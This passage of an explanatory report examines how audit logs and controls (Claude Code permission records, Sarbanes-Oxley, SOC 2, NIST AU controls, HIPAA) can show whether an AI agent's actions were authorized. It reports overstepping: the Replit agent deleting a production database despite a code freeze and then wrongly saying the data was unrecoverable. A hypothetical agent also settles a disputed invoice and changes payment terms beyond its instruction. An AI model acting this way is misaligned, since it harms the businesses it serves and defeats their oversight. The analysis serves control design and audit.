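| user_temporary | The user approved the action once, or allowed file access for the session |
| user_permanent | The user approved it and chose not to be asked again |
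| user_reject | The user refused |
| user_abort | The user closed the prompt without answering |
| hook | A script that the user or organization had installed |
| config | Claude Code, usually without asking, because of a rule, an earlier approval, the permission mode or the harmless nature of the tool |

None of the six sources names the classifier. Its approvals probably appear under "config", since that source includes the permission mode, but the entry doesn't show which of the possible reasons applied. A command that the user allowed by rule months ago could therefore look the same as one that the classifier allowed by interpreting a vague sentence. Claude Code does log changes of permission mode, which helps if the user switched during the session, but many sessions will start in auto mode now that it is the default.

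The documentation for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, listed the same six sources before the October rollout. Cowork's help page sorted actions into those the user approved, those the user rejected, and those that began automatically under existing permissions. An action that a classifier allows because the user probably wanted it doesn't fit well into any of these groups.

Claude Code keeps more detail about the actions it blocks than about those it approves. Users can see a list of recent denials, and an organization can install a script that captures each blocked command with the reason. Usually the reason is only the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", with no explanation of how the classifier interpreted the user's request. The script also doesn't run when the classifier approves an action, even though an investigator of unauthorized actions is mostly interested in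 approvals.

Even a denial may not reflect a judgment about permission. Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier fails to return a usable answer, and the same script captures those failures. In one test by Jing and colleagues, a guardrail stopped all 80 forbidden operations but correctly denied only 22. It blocked the other 58 because its output was unusable, and it blocked many operations that the user had authorized for the same kind of reason.

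The default export leaves out most of what an investigator would need to assess consent. It omits the text of the user's messages and the full commands, although an organization can choose to include both. It also logs a "user prompt" event for turns that Claude Code starts on its own, so the event doesn't prove that a person wrote anything. Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after 30 days unless someone changes the setting.

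A logged click proves that someone had the chance to refuse, but given the tester study, it is weak evidence that they understood the command. An optional tracing feature records how long Claude Code waited for a permission decision. A developer who approved a long deletion command in half a second probably didn't read it. An organization can also use a script to save the text of each plan a user approves, and can then compare later actions with it.

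If the branch deletion had a log entry reading "classifier: allow", it would show that a model had judged the developer's request to cover the deletion. It wouldn't show that the developer had given permission, because that depends on what the developer said or did. To check the model's judgment, an investigator would need the messages it received, the rules in force and the model's version. Claude Code can print the current rules, and a debugging log can identify the model. But when an organization exports its centrally managed settings to the audit log, Claude Code redacts free text, so a custom rule for the classifier would appear only as "[REDACTED]".

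## Financial reporting controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

A company whose agents pay suppliers or post accounting entries may have to satisfy an outside auditor as well as its own investigators. Since 1977, the Securities Exchange Act has required US public companies to maintain internal accounting controls. The provision, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2020), requires reasonable assurance that transactions and access to company assets follow "management's general or specific authorization".

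### General and specific authorization

A *specific authorization* approves one transaction, such as the purchase of a building. A *general authorization* is a standing policy for a class of transactions. Examples include price lists, customer credit limits, and a rule that the accounts-payable team may pay any invoice that matches a purchase order and a delivery record. Large companies run mostly on general authorization because management can't look at every sale and payment.

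An agent's payment therefore doesn't need its own approval, and the provision doesn't require a human to make it, but the authorization has to come from management. When an agent pays a matched invoice, it applies a policy that management adopted, and an auditor can check the match. When an agent told to "clear the overdue invoices" pays a contested bill, it has inferred that management's policy covers contested bills. The inference may be correct, for instance if the policy lets accounts-payable staff settle small disputes. In that case the authority comes from the policy, which the auditor will want to see.

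Some general authorizations are explicit enough that anyone can check a payment against them, such as "pay matched invoices up to $10,000". Others, such as "settle minor disputes on reasonable terms", require somebody to interpret "minor" and "reasonable". Management can leave that judgment to an experienced employee. If it wants to leave it to an agent, it should record that decision, because an auditor can't assume that a policy written for employees extends to software.

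### What Sarbanes-Oxley adds

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report, and to certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. Under section 404, management must assess *internal control over financial reporting* every year, which means the processes that give reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable. At larger public companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

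Most companies assess their controls against a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint initiative of five accounting and auditing associations. The 2013 framework has 17 principles in five components: the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. Emett's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), which COSO released in February 2026, applies these principles to generative AI. In *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026), the accounting firm Deloitte advises companies to treat this guidance as an extension of the 2013 framework and not as a rulebook.

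Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors, and the PCAOB's binding standard *AS 2201* governs audits of internal control. The auditor starts from the financial statements, identifies the accounts that could contain a material misstatement, and selects the controls that should prevent or catch one. The auditor then tests whether each selected control's design would work and whether the company operates it as designed. The standard ranks the types of test by the evidence they usually produce, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, observation, inspection of documents, and *re-performance*, in which the auditor carries out the control again. Asking staff is never enough on its own.

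The PCAOB has amended the paragraph of AS 2201 on planning the audit and added a new paragraph at the end of the standard, both effective December 15, 2026. The paragraphs on testing controls are unchanged. QC 1000, a separate standard on how audit firms manage the quality of their work, takes effect the same day. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved late changes to QC 1000 without moving that date, as Prickett reports in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation* (2026).

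A clean audit opinion is poor evidence that management authorized any particular payment an agent made. The auditor only has to search for *material weaknesses*, flaws in controls that leave a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going uncaught. A company can record an unauthorized payment in the right account, for the right amount and on the right date, so the payment need not cause a misstatement. AS 2201 covers controls against unauthorized use of assets, but only where such use could lead to a material misstatement.

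### A disputed invoice

In a hypothetical case, an accounts-payable manager tells an agent to "clear the overdue invoices". One of them, for $9,200, is overdue because a buyer has disputed $2,000 of it over missing goods. The agent writes to the supplier, agrees to settle for $8,500 and pays. The supplier also asks for faster payment in future, so the agent changes the payment terms in the supplier's record from 60 days to 30.

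Company policy lets accounts payable pay up to $10,000 without further approval, so the payment system passes the $8,500. But the size of the payment is a poor measure of what the agent gave away. The agent conceded $1,300 of the disputed $2,000 and changed the payment terms for every later invoice. If the company buys $600,000 of goods a year from this supplier, paying 30 days sooner ties up about $49,000 in cash, nearly five times the approval limit. To control such decisions, a company needs separate rules for settlements and payment terms.

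*Segregation of duties*, the control that splits requesting, approving and recording a transaction among different people, should also have stopped the agent. One agent negotiated the deal, edited the supplier's record, started the payment and recorded it. Uniqus Consultech's *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a consultancy paper with contributions from the head of internal audit at the software company Snowflake, proposes technical barriers that prevent the agent that processes invoices from editing supplier records and require separate authorization for payments, which the agent can neither give nor alter. With those barriers, the agent could have proposed the settlement but not completed it.

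Dividing the work among several agents can fail to separate duties. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that a coordinated group of agents can collapse separate roles into one process, and that agents sharing a model also share its flaws. A second agent might interpret "clear" just as the first did and approve the settlement. Emett also recommends separating the people who configure an AI system from those who approve its output. Otherwise, one person could loosen the agent's limits and then approve what it does.

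A human approver doesn't automatically solve the problem either. As Uniqus Consultech points out, if the agent drafts the justification and the manager only glances at it, the agent has effectively made the judgment. For significant judgments, the paper recommends that reviewers write down what they expect before they read the agent's reasoning. A manager who had read the buyer's complaint first would have been harder to persuade that $8,500 was a good settlement.

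#### The walkthrough and the evidence

To understand how a company processes payments, an auditor will often do a *walkthrough*, following one transaction from its origin to the financial records and asking staff at important steps what the procedures require. If a clerk settled the invoice, the auditor could also ask the clerk why. When an AI agent settled it, the manager can explain the policy but may know nothing about that settlement. The auditor could ask the agent, but its answer would be newly generated text and might not describe how it reached the decision.

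Re-performance is harder too. An auditor who repeats a match between an invoice and a purchase order can expect the same result, but an agent given the same inputs may act differently the second time, and the vendor may have withdrawn the version that made the payment. In a walkthrough, an auditor who follows an ordinary invoice that matched its purchase order may never see the steps for disputes, unless they ask what happens when an invoice doesn't match.

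For the disputed invoice, an auditor would probably request records like these:

| Record | What it can establish | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's instruction and the payment policy in force that day | Whether management had authorized settlements as a class | How far "clear" extends if the policy is silent |
| The schedule of approval limits and the agent's access rights | Whether the amount was within the limit, and whether the agent could edit supplier records | Whether management meant the agent to use that access |
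| The invoice, purchase order, delivery record and buyer's complaint | That the company had disputed part of the bill | Whether the agent received the complaint |
| The agent's inputs, actions, model version and settings | What information the agent had when it settled | Whether a careful employee would have done the same |
| The history of the supplier's record | When the terms changed, and under which account | Whether anyone considered the cost |

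Emett sets a stricter standard of evidence when management relies partly on AI output to support a financial control. If a manager approves an entry using only the AI system's match, the company should keep the prompt, configuration and model version, and be able to explain how it chose samples and resolved exceptions. If an employee repeats the match independently, less documentation may be enough.

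If a written policy allows only the purchasing department to settle disputes, the auditor's decision is easy because the agent broke the policy. If the policy doesn't mention disputes, the auditor has to ask management what it intended. Like ratification, that answer comes after the fact and is weaker evidence than a policy written beforehand.

### What a sample of 25 can miss

An auditor can't examine every payment by hand, so much of the testing relies on samples. AS 2201 ties the amount of testing to risk and doesn't fix a number, but 25 is a common sample size for a control that operates many times a day. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month and 2% of them, or 200, are unauthorized. The chance that a random sample of 25 contains only authorized actions is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, so the auditor would find nothing wrong more often than not.

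| True share of unauthorized actions | Chance that a sample of 25 contains none | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 2% | 60% | 149 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 10% | 7% | 29 |

If an auditor tests 25 transactions and finds no errors, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 11%. The same limit applies to tests of human clerks, but auditors have other evidence about clerks, such as their training and supervision, and a clerk who is unsure about a disputed bill can ask. An agent can also repeat one misreading across thousands of transactions before anyone notices.

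The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every unauthorized action in the sample. An auditor might mistake the settlement for an ordinary payment below the limit if the buyer's complaint is in another system. If auditors recognize only half of the unauthorized actions in the sample, a true rate of 2% looks like 1%, and the chance of finding none rises to 78%.

Auditors often test automated controls even less, sometimes with a single transaction of each type, because a conventional program handles identical inputs the same way. AS 2201 also allows *benchmarking*, in which an auditor reuses earlier test results after confirming that the program hasn't changed. Neither shortcut suits an agent well, because its behavior can vary between runs. Uniqus Consultech also warns that a vendor can change a model while customers keep using the same connection.

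A better approach is to use software to check every transaction against the rules that software can evaluate. It could list all payments on disputed invoices and all changes to payment terms for the auditor to concentrate on. If only 150 of the 10,000 actions involved disputes, a team could review them all. But the software can identify a disputed invoice only if someone has marked it as disputed. It would miss a buyer's complaint in an email unless a person or model had interpreted the email.

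Emett suggests that companies may have to redefine "control failure" for systems with variable output, setting tolerances for errors instead of a simple pass or fail. That is sensible for a task like reading amounts from scanned invoices, but it is harder to justify for permission, because a 2% tolerance would mean accepting 200 unauthorized actions a month in this example. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective despite an occasional deviation, but a company should at least set a much lower tolerance for unauthorized settlements than for misread invoice numbers.

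### One transaction across several systems

The records of the settlement would probably be split up, with the negotiation in the email system, the new payment terms in the accounting system, and the transfer at the bank. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), two technology-risk specialists at PwC, suggest that companies ask whether they could reconstruct an agent's transaction from start to finish, across every system involved, if an auditor picked it at random. They recommend central logging and a shared identifier that follows the transaction. Without an identifier, an auditor may have to match the records by amount and date.

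*Shared service accounts*, which several agents use, make this harder. If one agent proposes the settlement and another releases the payment, the log shows the same account for both steps, so the auditor can't tell whether the company separated the duties or one agent did everything. KPMG warns that shared accounts weaken the audit trail and tells companies to treat agents as privileged users, with traceable actions and no more access than they need. Uniqus Consultech would allow one account to serve several functions if each log entry also identifies the workflow, the version and the approver.

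Records can be complete without showing that nobody approved the combined effect of the actions they list. Acciarri and Sullivan describe a technology company whose agents worked in four business systems, though they don't say whether the company is real. When a sale closed, one agent recorded the revenue, another bought outside services to fulfill the contract, and a third raised the salesperson's commission. Each agent had permission for its own step, and every access review passed. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 sales on which the commission exceeded the profit left after paying for the outside services. Management had authorized each type of action, but nobody had reviewed the combined cost. To catch this, a company would need a rule for the whole sale, such as requiring a minimum profit before the commission can increase.

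Companies that use outside software often rely on a *SOC 1 report*, an independent accountant's report on the supplier's controls that affect its customers' financial reporting. KPMG cautions that a standard SOC 1 report may not address the risks of agents built into the software. A customer has to check whether the report covers those agents specifically, and which controls the supplier expects the customer to operate.

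### Whether the rules assume a human

Some critics think missing records are only part of the problem. In a paper on agents as participants in financial reporting, Li argues that sections 302 and 404 assume that humans design, operate and monitor controls, and that auditors can identify the operators and reconstruct the evidence. According to Li, opaque decisions by agents may weaken a chief executive's basis for certifying the controls.

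The wording of AS 2201 gives this argument some support, since the auditor must determine whether "the person performing the control possesses the necessary authority and competence". An auditor can look up a clerk's qualifications and place on an approval schedule, but it is less clear what would count as an agent's competence. Test results are the nearest equivalent to qualifications, but the tests may not include a case like the disputed invoice.

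However, companies have used automated controls for decades. Under AS 2201, auditors should generally expect these controls to carry less risk than manual ones if the company has effective controls over the underlying technology. The Exchange Act's requirement concerns management's authorization, regardless of who or what carries out the transaction. COSO has already published guidance on *robotic process automation*, software that follows fixed rules to do clerical work. Emett keeps COSO's 2013 framework as the foundation for generative AI. Officers also certify controls without knowing how every employee reached every decision.

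The second argument is right that these rules allow an agent to pay an invoice under a general authorization. It is less convincing about evidence, because the comparison with older automation holds only while the agent stays within rules that someone can check. A program that blocks payments above $10,000 applies a limit that management chose, but an agent that decides whether a complaint amounts to a dispute exercises judgment. An auditor has to evaluate that judgment with no fixed program logic to inspect and no clerk to question. Li's concern is strongest where the agent itself performs the control. Companies can avoid much of the difficulty by letting agents propose transactions and using conventional software or independent reviewers to approve them.

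### One register for employees and agents

A company could make the limits of a general authorization checkable by writing them into a register and testing every payment against it. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose such a system in *Provable Authority*. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells the system. The register lists who may act, for what purpose, up to what amount and with whose approval. An agent's only authority is a narrower share of what a listed person may delegate.

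In their example, a finance director named Jane may approve supplier payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver above $25,000. She delegates to a purchasing agent the power to pay approved cloud-service suppliers up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month. Each payment then goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a payment, and the system computes a *digest*, a short code derived from details such as the payee, account and amount. Changing any of them produces a different digest.
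2. A rules engine checks the proposal against the register, including whether anyone has revoked or changed the agent's authority.
3. The system reserves the amount from the agent's remaining monthly allowance.
4. If the payment passes, the system issues a credential that works once, for that digest only.
5. The software connected to the bank recomputes the digest from the actual payment instruction and refuses to pay if it differs.

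The reservation keeps an agent within its cumulative limit even when it submits several payments at once. Without it, an agent with $5,000 left for the month could submit two $4,000 payments at the same moment, have both checked against the same balance, and exceed its limit by $3,000. Because the system reserves the money for one payment before it considers the other, the second fails. A payment outside the agent's limits goes to people with the authority to approve it, who approve the exact digest. Their approval covers only that payment and leaves the agent's standing limits unchanged.

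These records would show an auditor which agent acted, who had delegated authority to it, which limits applied at that moment and how much of the allowance remained. Jane's own payments go through the same checks, so the auditor wouldn't need a separate method for agents. But the example is hypothetical, and Blackburn and colleagues describe a design rather than results from companies using it.

Under the agent's limits in this example, the $8,500 settlement would need human approval. A $4,800 settlement with an approved supplier could go through without it, unless the register excluded disputed invoices and the system knew about the dispute. The agent might also split the $8,500 into two payments of $4,250, each below the single-payment limit and together within an unused monthly allowance. To prevent this, the company would need a rule that adds up payments on the same invoice.

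The register can restrict payments by purpose and type, but someone has to decide which purpose or type applies. If the agent labels the settlement a routine invoice payment, the rules engine may work correctly but check the wrong rule. The digest can prove that the invoice didn't change after approval, but not that the company owed the full amount. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that an authorized person may be deceived about whether an invoice is legitimate. The change in payment terms from 60 days to 30 wouldn't count against a dollar limit, because it moved no money that day. Management would have to decide separately who may change payment terms, and make the accounting system enforce that decision.

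## SOC 2 reports and NIST's logging controls

Financial auditors examine an agent's actions mainly where they could distort the accounts. A company that lets a software supplier run agents on its data also has to consider other risks, such as whether an agent could delete records and whether anyone would notice. The usual evidence about the supplier's controls is a *SOC 2 report*, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on whether they meet the Trust Services Criteria. These criteria, published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier chooses which of the others to add.

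A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and results. Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*, a compliance vendor's guide, advises many organizations to plan directly for Type 2. This is sensible for agents because a well-designed limit on an agent may still fail in use. But a Type 2 report for January to June provides no evidence about an agent the supplier launched in August.

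Suppliers write their own controls, and the accounting firm Baker Tilly explains that the criteria set outcomes but leave the methods open. Under each criterion, the AICPA lists *points of focus*, which describe what good controls usually include. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a supplier's controls needn't address every point as long as they meet the criterion.

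### One deletion under four sets of criteria

Suppose a manager tells the agent in a supplier's personnel software to "remove the people who have left". The agent deletes 30 employee records, including six for people on parental leave. Four sets of AICPA criteria, each with its own code, could apply.

| Criteria | What an auditor would test | What the test establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Logical access (CC6) | Whether someone approved the agent's account and its rights | Access permission |
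| Monitoring (CC7) | Whether the supplier detects and investigates unusual events | Neither access permission nor authorization, though an alert may lead someone to ask |
| Change management (CC8) | Whether someone approved each change in a sample | Authorization of a particular action, if the supplier treats it as a change |
| Processing integrity (PI1) | Whether processing followed the supplier's specifications | Authorization of a particular action, if the specifications require evidence of it |

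The agent would probably pass the access test. Under CC6, a supplier must authorize users before issuing credentials, limit their access by role, and withdraw access they no longer need. Deleting records is part of this agent's job, and deleting the records of the 24 leavers required the same permission as deleting those of the six people on leave.

Monitoring depends on what counts as unusual. At a customer with 5,000 employees, 30 deletions in a day might be routine, and they wouldn't set off an alert with a threshold of 100. Even if an alert did go off, the supplier's security staff would see a burst of deletions but wouldn't know who had left the customer's company.

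CC8, the change management criterion, comes closest to addressing coverage. It requires the supplier to authorize, test and approve changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022, and Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* stresses that no one should be able to approve or test their own work. A coding agent that writes, tests and releases a change would fall short of that unless someone else approved the change. But suppliers generally apply CC8 to changes they make to the service, not to ordinary use such as a customer deleting records through the product. The auditor's sample would therefore probably never include the six people on leave.

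Processing integrity looks more promising, because Baker Tilly describes it as requiring systems to process data "with proper authorization" as well as accurately and completely. But the auditor has to start from the supplier's account of what the system should do. If the specification reads "the agent deletes records when a manager asks", all 30 deletions arguably complied. If it requires the agent to list the names and wait for the manager to confirm them, the auditor can check for the confirmation and would report its absence as an exception. The supplier can also leave processing integrity out of the examination.

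### What NIST requires in a log entry

The Trust Services Criteria don't prescribe the fields of a log entry. Organizations that want a more exact standard often turn to NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalog better known as SP 800-53. Federal agencies must use it, and many companies adopt parts of it. Companies can sometimes use the same evidence for both frameworks. For example, The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 LOW AU-3*, part of an online compliance reference, links NIST's rule on log content to two of the SOC 2 monitoring criteria.

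Three controls in the catalog's audit and accountability family matter most here.

**AU-3** requires an audit record to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects associated with it, according to the text reprinted in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE AU-3*. NIST's discussion of the control, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records*, mentions "user or process identifiers", so an entry may identify a program instead of a person.

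**AU-12** governs whether the system generates records. In Open Security Architecture's copy of the text, a system must be able to record certain types of event, and designated staff choose which types each component logs. An organization could log every deletion but not the agent's decision that "people who have left" included someone on leave, and still comply with AU-12 if such decisions weren't on its list of events.

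**AU-10**, the non-repudiation control, requires "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting on a person's behalf, performed certain actions. The organization normally chooses which actions to cover, but FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for US government use, sets a minimum. The minimum in FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability* is adding, modifying, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data. NIST includes AU-10 only in its baseline for high-impact systems, so many organizations that follow the catalog don't apply it.

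AU-10 applies easily to agents, because an agent is a process acting on someone's behalf. But the organization has to prove that the process performed the deletion, and a signature from the agent's key could do that without any evidence that the manager wanted the six records deleted.

If the supplier complied fully with all three controls, an investigator could expect the following:

| Question | Answer from a compliant record |
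|---|---|
| Who acted? | Yes, provided the agent has its own identity and doesn't borrow the manager's |
| For whom? | Usually, if the system treats the manager as an individual associated with the event |
| With what access? | Not from the entry alone, because AU-3 doesn't require the agent's rights; the investigator needs the account's permissions on that day |
| Did what the person said cover this action? | No |

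An organization could add the missing information under an optional enhancement to AU-3, which covers further details of the organization's choosing. These might include the manager's exact words and the list of names the agent compiled. But this can conflict with another enhancement, which limits personal information in audit records. If a manager writes "remove Anna, she's not coming back after her illness", logging those words puts health information in the audit record. In practice, organizations tend to record the basics. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AU-3 Content of Audit Events* lists the date and time, system component, type of event, identity of the user or subject, and whether the event succeeded.

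### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which sells tools for making software by chatting with a model. He had declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had acted without permission and had "panicked" when it saw empty query results. It also told him the data was unrecoverable, but he restored an earlier version.

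Authorization is unusually easy to judge here because Lemkin had explicitly forbidden the action. It is harder to tell whether any standard control would have responded to that prohibition.

An access review under CC6 could have found the underlying weakness before the deletion. The agent had write access to the live database while developing the application, and a reviewer applying *least privilege*, the principle that each account gets only the access it needs, should have objected. But that objection would have applied even without a freeze. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. This separation protects the live data whether or not the agent interprets a freeze correctly.

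Monitoring under CC7 could have raised an alarm when the tables emptied. By then the data was gone, but an early alarm helps with recovery. The alarm responds to the size of the deletion, so an approved migration that cleared the same tables would also trigger it.

A freeze is a change-management control, so it fits naturally under CC8. Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and he complained that Replit offered no way to enforce one. In a company with conventional controls, the release system would store the freeze dates and reject any change during that period without emergency approval. It would have blocked the agent's command, unless the agent could reach the database by another route. Masad also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code, which would serve a similar purpose.

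An auditor testing CC8 afterwards might still have missed the deletion. Suppose a company made 400 approved changes in a year and an agent made one unapproved change. If the auditor samples from the 400 approval tickets, every sampled change will have an approval, because the unapproved change never produced a ticket. The auditor has to start from the database's log of changes and look for the matching tickets. Even then, a sample of 25 would probably miss a single deletion, so it would be better to match the whole log by computer.

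It is also doubtful that a SOC 2 examination of Replit would have covered the incident, because Lemkin was a customer and the database belonged to his application. Coverage of the agent's conduct inside customers' applications would depend on how Replit described its service and what it had promised customers. SOC 2 reports also list controls that the supplier expects customers to operate, and a supplier could include the protection of production data among them.

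Together with other records, the standard log fields could have shown that the deletion was unauthorized, but they could not have shown it alone. An entry that met AU-3 would show the command, the time, the database and the account. If the agent used the application's ordinary database account, the investigator would also need Replit's session records to show that the agent, not Lemkin, issued the command. The conversation, with reliable timestamps, would establish that Lemkin declared the freeze before the deletion and hadn't lifted it.

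This depends on the prohibition being explicit. If Lemkin had written only "be careful with the database this week", the same records would have left room for argument. The agent's confession adds little in either case, because the agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover the data.

### Tracing an action to a human sponsor

Lemkin knew which agent had acted and who had been instructing it, which many organizations would struggle to establish. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 28% of organizations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Strata Identity paid for the survey. It sells identity-management software and stands to gain if companies worry about tracing their agents.

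The respondents also judged their own organizations, and nobody checked whether they could trace an action when asked. People tend to overrate their own controls, so the true share could be lower than 28%. But "across all environments" is a demanding standard. A company that can trace every agent in its main cloud system but not in one old application would fall outside the 28%.

An agent's human sponsor may not be the person whose instruction it acted on. Companies often name an employee as an agent's owner, responsible for its access and eventual retirement. If 200 colleagues use that agent, tracing a deletion to the owner doesn't identify the colleague who asked for it. Surapani and colleagues set a fuller standard, under which each consequential action should be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented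 deployments that reliably met all three conditions. The survey figure covers only the first condition.

### The AICPA's draft and NIST's unfinished overlays

The SOC 2 criteria in force as of early December 2026 date from 2017 and contain nothing specific to AI. EY (2022) told its clients that the AICPA's 2022 revision updated only the points of focus, not the criteria themselves.

In October 2026 the AICPA published draft criteria for SOC 2. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft would merge overlapping criteria, drop some, and add requirements in areas that need more attention. New points of focus would cover AI governance, monitoring of models, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data, disclosure of AI-generated output, and risks from automated decisions. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* adds that the AICPA intends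 the new criteria specifically for examinations that produce SOC 2 reports and SOC 3 reports, which are shorter versions for the general public.

Prompt manipulation and automated decisions are both relevant to agents. An auditor who followed those points of focus might ask how a supplier stops an email from redirecting its agent, or who reviews decisions that the agent makes alone. But if points of focus remain optional, a supplier could meet the new criteria without addressing either topic. And no topic on Umesh's list directly concerns whether a user's instruction covered a given action.

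The AICPA will accept comments on the draft until January 15, 2027. If it adopts the draft, the criteria will apply to engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027, though suppliers may use them earlier. A supplier that waits and begins its first twelve-month period in January 2028 might not have a report under the new criteria until early 2029.

In November the AICPA also proposed changes to the rules for how management describes the system in the report, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). A customer would look there to learn whether the supplier uses agents and what those agents can do, so a good disclosure rule could be as useful as a new control.

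NIST is further behind on agents. It plans a series of *overlays*, which select, modify and supplement the SP 800-53 controls to suit a particular technology. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed uses, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. NIST has published only a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026. It renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

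NIST had hoped to issue a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, and to work through the uses one at a time. It hasn't released a draft of either agent overlay. The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST says they are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An agent overlay could still address permission, for example by using AU-3's optional enhancement to require that each record include the user's instruction.

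### Whether flexible criteria are enough

Suppliers don't have to wait for either body, because the criteria leave methods open. The supplier of the personnel software could write this control today: "Before deleting more than five records, the agent lists them by name and a manager confirms the list." An accountant could test it under processing integrity by taking a sample of deletions and looking for the confirmed lists. Baker Tilly, writing about AI in general, recommends building AI-specific controls into the existing framework, including traceable records of how AI systems interact with data.

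A good practical argument for this approach is that agents differ widely, and a rule written for coding agents in 2024 would probably fit today's badly. A supplier knows which of its agent's actions could hurt a customer and can revise its controls without waiting years for a new standard. The AICPA has long regarded flexibility as a strength. When the AICPA was drafting the current criteria, PwC noted the responsible committee's view that they allowed "a great deal of flexibility in application".

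But a competitor could write a much easier control, such as "The security team reviews the agent's access rights every quarter." If its other controls were adequate, both suppliers could receive clean opinions. Only the first would have evidence that managers confirmed particular deletions, because the competitor's control covers just access permission. A purchasing department that checks only whether a supplier has a SOC 2 report would treat the two as equals.

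Suppliers can also stretch a criterion to fit a product. Roval AI, which sells tools for managing agents, claims that checking for drift every 15 minutes satisfies the change-management criterion, CC8.1. But a drift check finds a change after it has happened, whereas CC8.1 requires someone to authorize and approve it. An agent could wipe a database up to 15 minutes before the tool detected it. One auditor might well reject the claim, but another might accept it alongside other controls, and the customer would have to read the report closely to find out which controls supported the opinion.

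A Type 2 report lists the controls, the tests and the results, so customers can compare suppliers despite the flexible criteria if they have the time and expertise to read two long reports side by side. This doesn't help much when a supplier has written no control for particular actions, because the report then contains no test results for them. The criteria allow a careful supplier to prove a good deal about authorization, but a clean opinion is weak evidence that any given supplier has done so. A customer should ask the supplier which control ties an agent's consequential actions to a user's instruction, and how the auditor tested it.

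A common set of tests would make the comparison easier. The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) are developing a certification for AI systems and agents, which they call the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for agents (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The Journal of Accountancy reports that the certification is still in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

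## Access logs for patient records under HIPAA

Hospitals have relied on inferred authorization for decades. A hospital can't predict which employees will need a given patient's record, so it lets many of them open it, logs each access, and checks afterwards whether the people who looked had a reason. Someone auditing an AI agent that acted on inferred authorization faces much the same problem as the hospital's reviewer.

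These logs exist largely because of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a 1996 US law. Under it, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulates how hospitals, other care providers, insurers and their suppliers handle health information.

### What HIPAA requires

HIPAA's Security Rule covers electronic records. The eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* requires "audit controls", which are mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems holding electronic health information. The rule doesn't list the fields a log entry must contain, so it is less exact than NIST's AU-3. Hospitals must also give each user a unique name or number, and another part of the rule requires them to review audit logs and access reports regularly.

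Hospitals may grant access rights to "persons or software programs", so an agent can hold them. Whether the agent needs its own identifier is less clear. The rule defines a user as a person or entity with authorized access, and a hospital could argue that an agent is neither, only a tool that a physician uses. But the identifier's stated purpose is "identifying and tracking user identity", and it does this poorly if the physician and the agent share one.

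The Privacy Rule limits what people may do with records they can access. Its *minimum necessary* standard (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to limit health information to the minimum necessary "to accomplish the intended purpose" of a use, disclosure or request. AU-3 has no requirement about purpose.

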